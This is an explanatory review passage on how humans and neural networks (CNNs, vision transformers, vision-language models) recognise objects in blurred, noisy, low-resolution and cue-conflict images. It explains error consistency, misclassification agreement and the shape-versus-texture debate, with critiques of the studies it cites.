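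The distortions were synthetic and new, so the models had probably never trained on them, which makes the result stronger than a win on familiar blur or noise. But the paper compares people with the best models it tested, and older networks such as ResNets remained far behind on the more complex distortions. Some models have caught up with people, but this finding does not extend to CNNs in general.

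*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compares people and networks more directly, using blur. Four sighted people and 14 vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images paired with text, named the objects in greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur. At a blur equivalent to 20/165 eyesight, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. (Someone with 20/165 eyesight has to stand 20 feet from a letter to read it, while a person with normal sight can read it from 165 feet.) On clear photographs, Gemini scored 98–99%, even when its instructions described a viewer with poor sight.

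Chen added up the accuracy each model lost across the blur levels and divided it by the corresponding total for people, so a ratio of 1 means equal losses. Chen counted a model as equal to people if the 90% confidence interval for this ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25, and seven of the 14 models met that standard. The human data come from only four people, and equal total losses can hide differences at particular blur levels. But this test would be unlikely to miss a gap like the one between people and AlexNet.

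Recent evidence about noise is scarcer, although the gap there was wide in 2017. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that people are typically more accurate than models across the degradations that Geirhos and colleagues used, but that models now outperform people on some corruptions, without naming noise among them. For low resolution, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reduced images in six steps to as little as 1/32 of their original height and width, and also applied blur, noise, compression and occlusion, but it compared the models' accuracy with their own predictions rather than with people's accuracy. These comparisons with large models therefore include no equivalent yet of Torralba's pixel counts, although Chen's result gives some reason to expect a small gap, because blur and low resolution remove much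 of the same detail.

People may still have an advantage with everyday photographs that combine several faults. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which blur, rotation or bad framing obscures the label. Sighted people could recognise the products, such as a particular flavour of canned soup. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models did not fully and accurately identify any of them. Garg, Morgan and colleagues chose the pictures to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not give a failure rate, and newer models may do better. The task is also harder than choosing among 16 categories, since "soup" would not be a full answer.

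People and models also differ in how well they identify what has happened to an image. *DistortBench* (2026) asked people and VLMs to identify 27 types of distortion. People recognised the over-smoothed look of a denoised picture 83.3% of the time, against an average of 26.2% for the models. The human figure is the majority vote of three annotators on a small number of pictures. The test only covers naming the distortion, and a model that doesn't notice the smoothing can still recognise a dog in the picture.

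### Two routes to the same answer

A threshold measures how much information an observer needs to reach a given accuracy, but does not identify which information the observer used. In De Cesarei and colleagues' work, people could tell animals from vehicles using only frequencies below about 11 cycles per image, or only those above about 65. The two ranges do not overlap, so neither is necessary. A clear photograph contains both, and the thresholds do not show which one people rely on then, or whether they combine them.

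For the networks, the two ranges did overlap on ordinary pictures. ResNet-50 needed frequencies up to about 20 cycles in one test and from about 11 cycles upwards in the other, so it might have needed the band in between. After whitening, the ranges no longer overlapped for any of the three newer networks, and they too could succeed with either coarse structure or fine detail. Even a perfect match between thresholds would not show which cues were used within each range.

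## Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers with the same threshold can still fail on different images. If a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 blurred photographs, they may miss the same 20, or each may miss 20 that the other recognised. Researchers tell these cases apart by comparing the answers image by image. Dodge and Karam found only a weak correlation between the errors of people and networks, and later studies have measured the overlap more carefully.

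### Agreement beyond chance

Two observers who are usually right will agree on many images even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it by adapting Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters. It counts each answer only as right or wrong. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

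$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts. Take a person who is right on 80 of 100 images and a network that is right on 60, with invented results:

| Outcome | Images expected by chance | Images observed |
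|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 32 | 25 |
| Only the network right | 12 | 5 |

Expected agreement is 0.56 and observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is 0.14 divided by 0.44, or about 0.32.

Kappa could have been at most 0.55 here, because even if the network had succeeded only on images that the person also recognised, the two would have differed on 20 images. This limit falls as the two accuracies move further apart. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 regardless of what the other does.

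Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more concrete way to read the number. Imagine that the network copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and responds independently on the rest. Then

$$\kappa = p_{copy} \cdot \frac{2p_1(1-p_1)}{1-c_{exp}}$$

where p_copy is the copied share and p₁ is the person's accuracy. When the two accuracies are equal, the fraction is 1 and kappa is simply the copied share. In the example the fraction is 0.73, so a kappa of 0.32 corresponds to copying about 44% of the results. The fraction is also 1 whenever the person is right on exactly half the images, whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend such images for comparing networks that differ in accuracy.

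### The same wrong label

Error consistency treats all wrong answers the same, whereas misclassification agreement distinguishes between them, for example between "cat" and "truck" when the picture shows a bird. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement with an analogy to exams, where shared wrong answers can reveal more about how two students think than shared right ones.

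Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers missed. It takes the share of these images to which they gave the same wrong label and corrects it for chance, as in kappa. The chance level is calculated from how often each observer gave each label on those images. Suppose the person and the network in the example chose the same wrong label for 9 of the 15 images they both missed, and would be expected to match on 3 by chance. Misclassification agreement would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

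Both measures are unreliable when there are few errors. In the 14 responses that Kabgere printed, all three errors matched the network's wrong label, so misclassification agreement is 1. Error consistency, pooled over those responses, is 0.66, but it would be 0.11 over all 120 responses if the other 106 were correct.

### The first comparisons

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen CNNs with ten people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. The table gives average error consistency on the cue-conflict images.

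| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50, and neither matched people's errors more closely than the 2012 network AlexNet did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

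The low values are weaker evidence for this than they look, because people were so much more accurate than the network. With shape counted as the right answer, people averaged about 78% on the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 scored 18%. At those accuracies kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, which limits kappa to about 0.05, so a value near zero adds little to what the accuracies already show.

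This problem doesn't arise with ordinary photographs, because people and CNNs both scored about 96% on them. More accurate networks were, if anything, less consistent with people on these photographs. But only two people took part in that test, and at 96% accuracy there are few errors to compare.

### Seventeen sets of altered images

The 2018 experiments on twelve kinds of degradation could not show whether people and networks failed on the same images, because different people had seen different images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated them with four people per degradation, all of whom saw the same images, and added sketches, stylised images and the three kinds of altered image from 2020. The resulting collection, modelvshuman, contains 85,120 trials from 90 people, which the paper compared with results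 from 52 models. The paper's averages leave out the easiest level of each degradation and any level at which people scored below 20%.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

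CLIP is an early VLM trained to match pictures with captions, and the version in the table uses a vision transformer to process images. Noisy Student is a CNN trained partly on labels produced by another network. It was the most accurate of the 52 models and more accurate than people overall, but a plain ResNet-50 made errors more like people's.

On twelve of the image sets, including noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blur), people were more robust, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. Some of that relationship may be arithmetic, because the highest kappa a model can reach rises as its accuracy approaches the human level.

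Networks agreed with one another much more than with people, and their training images seem to affect this agreement more than their design does. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, but 0.44 between a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and one trained on stylised versions of them. The gap was wider on line drawings, with 0.68 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and 0.10 for the two ResNet-50s. It almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

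### How precise the measure is

None of these averages came with a confidence interval for each model. Klein and colleagues added these intervals in 2025 by bootstrapping, which means drawing images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which images were in the test.

Estimates of error consistency, measured by kappa, depend a good deal on the images sampled. In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval with 400 images was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 data. Averaging over many conditions narrows the interval, and people still agree with one another more than models agree with people. The ranking of models is less certain. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's, although the broad order was fairly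 stable, with about 94% of pairs staying in the same order in an average resampling. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, a version of CLIP came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, but most of the modelvshuman experiments have 160 images at each level of degradation. *LAION-C* also uses error consistency, and according to Klein and colleagues its results have no confidence intervals either.

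### One scale of difficulty for 65 conditions

Averaging over levels of degradation may also mix images that people find easy with images that nobody can recognise, because blur and noise settings have no common unit. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put 65 conditions from modelvshuman on one scale of difficulty, measured by human accuracy. Each condition is one level of one kind of alteration, with responses from four people.

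The scores use the logit of each accuracy a, ln(a/(1−a)), which spreads out values near 100%. A condition's score is its average logit minus the average for unaltered images, divided by the standard deviation for unaltered images. On unaltered images, the average logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A condition in which people average a logit of 0, or 50% accuracy, therefore has a score of −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6.

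A clustering method then divided the scores into four regimes. In the reference regime, people do about as well as on unaltered images. Their accuracy is moderately lower under mild degradation, much lower under severe degradation, and at chance under extreme degradation. Xu and colleagues call the mild and severe regimes "near" and "far" out-of-distribution. They excluded the extreme regime from the comparison with models because strategy can't be inferred from errors made by guessing.

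People confused categories in more similar ways under different alterations of similar difficulty than under different levels of one alteration. Under mild degradation, they often failed on the same images and gave the same wrong labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false leads, damaged images that suggest the same wrong answer to several people. Under severe degradation, agreement on the wrong label fell faster than agreement on which images were hard. At 5% contrast, for example, people agreed closely on which images they could recognise but rarely made the same mistake on the rest.

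The study compared people with 31 models: 13 CNNs, nine models classed as vision transformers, and nine VLMs. For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model resembles people as closely as people resemble one another.

VLMs had the most consistently human-like errors. Under mild degradation, CNNs were more human-like than vision transformers, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clear images. Under severe degradation, the transformers were more human-like than CNNs and matched the VLMs. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the CNN and transformer results, but its abstract and rankings agree with the order given here.) These patterns varied with the type of degradation. Vision transformers were more human-like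 than CNNs even under mild blur, while CNNs remained competitive at severely reduced contrast. For severe blur and severe noise, the error consistency between CNNs and people was close to zero.

Dividing by human agreement does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy. If people recognise half the images in a condition and a CNN is at chance among 16 categories, kappa cannot exceed 0.125. The values near zero show that CNNs stop behaving like people under severe blur and noise, but they may reflect only the loss of accuracy rather than a different pattern of errors.

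No model came close to the human ceiling overall, though several approached it on misclassification agreement when degradation was mild. The ceiling is uncertain because it is based on only four people, who form six pairs. The rankings also used only one level of each alteration per regime.

The advantage of VLMs may come from their training data rather than from language, because they trained on far more images than the CNNs and most of the transformers, which trained on ImageNet. The design of the image encoder also matters, because VLMs built on a CNN were more human-like under mild degradation than under severe degradation, just as ordinary CNNs were. The comparison between CNNs and transformers has fewer confounds, but the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The VLMs were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are years older than the Gemini model that matched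 human accuracy on blurred photographs in Chen's study. We don't yet know whether newer models also fail on the same images as people.

### Shared errors without a shared strategy

Similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different methods but produce the same result. In vision, different strategies can lead to similar errors mainly because some images are hard for almost any method. An observer who relies on outlines and one who relies on fur may both fail to recognise a dog that is mostly hidden behind a fence.

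Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that 46.0% of the images in ImageNet's validation set were classified correctly by every CNN tested and 11.5% by none. Suppose two networks respond independently to the remaining 42.5% and each gets half of them right. They would agree on about 79% of all images, against 56% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.52. That is higher than the agreement between people on cue-conflict images, even though the two networks' responses are unrelated on every image where they could differ. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which images the CNNs all got right and which they all got wrong, so at least some of the difficulty is visible to people, who may recognise images quite differently.

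Low error consistency is not conclusive evidence of different strategies either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that zero error consistency rules out a shared strategy, but this holds only if observers respond reliably. Two people may use the same cues and still fail on different images because one blinked or both were guessing. Agreement between people gives some idea of how much randomness to expect, so comparing it with the agreement between a model and people is more informative than a low kappa alone.

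Misclassification agreement, where a person and a network give the same wrong answer, is stronger evidence of a shared strategy than failure on the same images, because an image can be hard without suggesting a particular wrong answer. But different cues can lead to the same mistake. When a person and a network both mistake a blurred bird for a cat, the person may have seen a pointed ear in the outline while the network responded to a patch of mottled brown.

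## Which cues carry recognition: texture, local shape and global shape

A blurred bird can resemble a cat in its mottled surface (texture), one pointed corner (local shape) or its outline (global shape). Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Local shape is the form of parts and short contours, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts.

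Researchers disagree about whether CNNs use texture, local shape or global shape, partly because their experiments measure two different things. An observer's preference is the cue that wins when two cues point to different answers. Its dependence on a cue is the accuracy it loses when that cue is missing. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class, with texture counting for 3 and shape for 2. Given a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, it scores elephant 3 and cat 2, so it always prefers texture. But if an ordinary cat photograph loses its texture, cat still scores 2 and every other class 0, so the network loses no accuracy and does not depend on texture.

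### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known test of preference is the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made their pictures with style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to describe two images. The program describes a photograph of an object by the CNN's feature maps, which record what appears where. It describes a picture of a texture by how strongly each pair of feature maps responds together, averaged over the whole picture, which discards position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until they fit both descriptions. The result might be the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin.

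The experiment combined 160 objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had recognised. People saw each combined picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and clicked on the category they had seen. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

If an observer gives the shape's category n_s times and the texture's category n_t times, then

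$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of cases. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%.

The preference for texture is not built into the design of these networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Ordinary ImageNet photographs can be classified fairly well from small patches. A network that combined evidence from windows of 9×9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of them. When the same design was trained and tested on repainted pictures, it did so for 10.0%.

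Some larger models come closer to people's shape preference. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a preference of 87% for its largest vision transformer.

### Problems with the conflict pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment. First, the pictures meant to supply only texture also supply colour and local shape. A "chair texture", for instance, contains recognisable pieces of chairs. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, so a network that adds up local evidence receives far more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape.

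The first two objections could explain much of the networks' preference for texture. The icons could have affected only the human results, and they seem unlikely to explain a figure as high as 95.9%. But Burgert and colleagues used written category names in a different task, so their data do not show how much the icons mattered.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. In the study, 88 people identified either the shape or the texture in a sample of the pictures. Agreement among them, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. When CNNs trained on ImageNet could choose among all their classes, they named the shape for an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture for 21%.

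The shape percentage does not show such failures. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 80%, the same as one that names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. A network's shape preference can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues also compared the networks' results on the conflict pictures with those on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" half of the conflict test rose and fell with accuracy on edge drawings, but only weakly with accuracy on silhouettes. A high shape score may therefore reflect networks using short contours rather than the whole outline.

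Their own test shows shape and texture in separate pictures, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (such as strawberries). It scores a network by how high the correct class ranks among all its answers. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. Three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, all preferred shape. On the conflict pictures, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had a statistically significant preference for shape.

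These scores depend on the choice of classes, because the shapes and textures belong to different objects. A score of 0.49 means ResNet-50 ranks hourglass-like shapes about as well as strawberry-like textures. It does not show which cue the network would follow for a cat, which has both a distinctive outline and distinctive fur.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence instead. They took 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and removed or weakened one cue at a time:

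- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled them.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. They then chose a category or clicked "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

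| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

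(An appendix gives the same figures for people and ResNet-50 as plain accuracies. Since both scored at least 93% on the original photographs, the difference is a few points at most.)

Every observer in the table lost the most accuracy on the 6×6 shuffle. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more than people did, but training it longer on more varied pictures removed much of the gap without changing its design. CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the conflict experiment.

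The 6×6 shuffle cuts contours that cross tile borders and separates parts that belong together, but it can leave local shape intact within a tile. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so each tile was about 37 pixels wide and could contain an eye or a door handle. The results show that the basic ResNet-50 needs intact structure wider than about 37 pixels, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects from small patches of texture alone.

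### How much each change removes

A network kept 80% of its accuracy when a bilateral filter reduced texture, but only 28% when a 6×6 shuffle disrupted local shape. The two changes were not equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that neither change removes its cue completely. The larger drop in accuracy may therefore reflect the more severe change rather than a greater need for shape.

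Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues drew these borders onto photographs without moving any tiles. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, still scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle. The false edges explain part of the older network's loss, but the broken arrangement matters more. The newer ResNet-50 may also have had an advantage, because it was trained on pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in from other photographs, which Burgert and colleagues warn resembles the shuffle.

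Another problem is that most of the 800 photographs were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain plenty of whatever the network uses, so it can lose some of this evidence and still classify them correctly. A separate analysis avoids this selection by covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In that analysis, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture caused nearly twice as large a loss as on the selected photographs, perhaps partly because telling breeds of dog apart requires more detail than recognising a dog. Shuffling was still the more harmful change in 88% of the classes.

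The scoring rule also lowered the networks' results, because an answer counted as correct only if its category had more than half of the total softmax probability. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. This brings ConvNeXtV2 to about the human level, but the ranking of the cues stays the same.

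Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare changes of equal severity. They point out that the earlier measures of shape compare edges at the same positions in two pictures. Moving a whole photograph five pixels to the side therefore lowers its shape score sharply, though the object looks the same. Their alternative measures how well the categories can still be separated. It describes each picture by the strength of its patterns at several scales and positions, using fixed formulas instead of a trained network, and then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. For any set of pictures, separability is

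$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where z_i describes picture i, μ_k is the average of the n_k pictures in category k, and μ is the average of all pictures. J is large when the categories lie far apart and the pictures within each lie close together. The damage done by a change is

$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

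which is 0 if the categories are as separable as before, and 1 if their averages coincide.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and applied a wavy distortion to disrupt shape. At equal values of this index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. They conclude that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

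This reversal doesn't settle the question, because Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the scale. A bilateral filter keeps strong edges, whereas blur softens them. In one typical setting, blur cut the agreement between the edges of the original and the altered picture to 57%, so some of the loss they attribute to texture could come from missing local shape. Their distortion also bends an object without separating its parts, so it may disrupt shape less than a shuffle does. Two operations that damage the index equally may also not do equal damage to the information that a network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the operations and the index, and they did not test whether people could recognise the pictures.

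Their result shows that blur removes a cue that CNNs need more than vision transformers do, whatever that cue is called. In the typical setting, the CNNs kept 68% of their accuracy on average and the transformers kept 84%. The difference grew as blur increased.

### Scrambled pixels and broken outlines

Stronger changes to images show that a network needs little shape information if it can train without it. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) compared 32 people with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VOneResNet-50, a ResNet-50 whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex. The photographs were 320 pixels wide and showed ten kinds of object. The experimenters moved square tiles, scrambled the pixels inside tiles, or scrambled the pixels within regions that followed the picture's outlines. The table gives three of the 34 conditions.

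| Change | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles of 40×40 pixels moved | 53.4% | 86.8% |
| All pixels scrambled across the picture | 12.8% | 47.5% |
| Half the pixels scrambled within 64 regions | 99.0% | 75.5% |

Shuffling an image's tiles nearly halved people's accuracy, but ResNet-50 did as well as on intact photographs (86.2%). When every pixel was scrambled, which leaves only the proportions of the colours, people were close to the chance level of 10%, but ResNet-50 was right almost half the time. People did better when the outlines of regions survived.

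However, the comparison is uneven because a fresh copy of each network trained for 70 epochs on each kind of change, while people practised on 11 pictures in total. The networks' results show that colours and the contents of tiles are enough to classify these ten kinds of object after training, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses those cues.

The human figures come from three pictures per condition, but the network figures in the table come from 3,925 test pictures. When the experimenters gave the networks the same three pictures as people, a network could score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. ResNet-101 recognised one of the three intact photographs, although it scored 86% on the full set. The experimenters report in the text that the overall difference between people and networks is significant, but the p-value in the supplement is 0.12 for each ResNet. VOneResNet-50 did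 differ significantly from people. However, it also scored about 5% in several conditions with scrambled regions, half the chance rate, so something probably went wrong in its training or testing.

Outline figures test shape recognition without colour or texture cues. Tang and Ley (2023), in *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, removed varying amounts of the perimeter from regular polygons and tested whether networks could still classify them. They found that the networks' behaviour conflicted with people's, even on these simple shapes. However, polygons are very different from the photographs on which networks usually train, so such failures are weak evidence about how networks recognise everyday objects.

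In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on familiar objects drawn as short, separate fragments of their contours. Recognising the objects requires joining the fragments into longer lines, a process called contour integration. People did well even with few fragments. Most models scored barely above chance, and only those trained on billions of images approached human accuracy.

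The arrangement of parts is another aspect of global shape. *Visual anagrams reveal hidden differences in holistic shape processing across vision models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. An observer that only collects local patches cannot tell the two pictures apart. The best models were large vision transformers trained either without labels or with text, including DINOv2. Some current models can therefore use global shape when the task requires it, which a shape percentage from conflict pictures does not establish.

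### Minimal recognisable images

Tiny crops of photographs show how abruptly recognition can fail. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly trimmed a photograph or lowered its resolution and showed each version to new people. They stopped at a minimal recognisable image, which most people could name even though most could not name any slightly smaller or coarser version. Removing a thin strip or a little resolution could make an eagle's head or a horse's leg unrecognisable to most people.

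The networks that Ullman and colleagues tested showed a much smaller drop in accuracy than people did between the minimal images and the next reduced versions. They took this as a sign that people use features of these images that the networks had not learned. But people's answers had determined which images counted as minimal. If a network's accuracy fell several steps earlier or later, it would hardly change at the point where people's accuracy fell sharply.

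Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search for minimal patches using a network's answers instead of people's. The network's recognition also dropped sharply at the next step, so the original difference came at least partly from testing the network at the limit of human recognition. Some drop is inevitable with this procedure, because the search ends where recognition fails. The sharp drops also do not show that people and the network need the same patches, or use the same features in them.

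People's average accuracy can fall smoothly as resolution drops, even when their recognition of individual pictures fails abruptly, at a different size for each picture. Whether a particular 32×32 picture is recognisable may depend on a few pixels that show where an ear meets a head.

### Texture and shape at 32 pixels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sharp photographs at least 224 pixels wide. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles of a pattern across its width, which is equivalent to a pattern that repeats every 14 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to 32 pixels removes anything finer, including the texture of most fur, feathers and fabric. Colour remains, and broad zebra stripes may too.

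The distinction between local and global shape also changes with image size. A 33×33-pixel window covers about 2% of a 224×224 photograph but all of a 32×32 one. A tile from the 6×6 shuffle is larger than the whole 32×32 image. The same filters can therefore respond to a patch of fur in one network's input and to the outline of a whole cat in another's.

Two experiments with scrambled pictures suggest how much this matters. Before the 32-person study, Crowder and Malik tried similar changes on 32×32 photographs in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022). They were the only human participants, so the human results are weak evidence, but the network results from the two experiments can be compared. In both, ResNet-50 was trained on pictures divided into an 8×8 grid of tiles, which were 40 pixels wide in the large photographs and 4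 pixels wide in the small ones.

| Change | Accuracy at 320×320 | Accuracy at 32×32 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles moved, contents intact | 86.8% | 29.4% |
| Tiles in place, contents scrambled | 72.5% | 42.7% |

The network recognised large photographs better when the tiles kept their contents than when they kept their arrangement, and the reverse was true for small photographs. ResNet-101 showed the same reversal. A 40×40 tile has room for an eye or a stretch of fur, whereas a 4×4 tile has only 16 pixels and provides little information once it has moved. The experiments also used different pictures and numbers of classes (10 and 100), so resolution may not be the only cause. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a preference for texture at 224 pixels carries over to 32.

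How well a network copes with low resolution also depends on its training. A network trained on sharp photographs may have learned to use fine texture, which low resolution removes, and had no reason to learn to do without it. A network trained on 32×32 pictures, such as Kabgere's, had no fine texture to learn from. If it relies on texture, as Kabgere concluded, the texture must be coarse, such as a few blotches of brown and white.

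A stronger preference for shape may not help a network recognise blurred images. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs was more robust than the ordinary one to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to blur. They suggest that the repainted images contained too much fine detail. The network may have learned to follow sharp contours, which blur removes along with texture. People who recognise a face from the hairline and the set of the shoulders use much coarser shape.

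## What changes when networks are trained on degraded images

The choice of training images affects which kinds of degradation a network can handle, as the repainted photographs show. Retraining a network on degraded images can also show whether it fails on them because of its design or because its original training set contained none.

To test the effect of degraded images, researchers train two copies of the same network design with the same labels and amount of training, but degrade the images for only one copy. Any consistent difference between the copies then comes from the images. If the copy trained on degraded images behaves more like people, lack of experience with such images explains at least part of the original gap between people and the network. If it doesn't, the design isn't necessarily the cause, because training on a different mix of images might have narrowed the gap.

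### Training on one distortion at a time

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained nine copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories. One was trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of the others on photographs with one alteration, such as blur, low contrast or noise, at the strengths used in the tests. The specialised networks outperformed people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on. A purely feedforward CNN can therefore recognise objects in strong noise if it has been trained on that noise.

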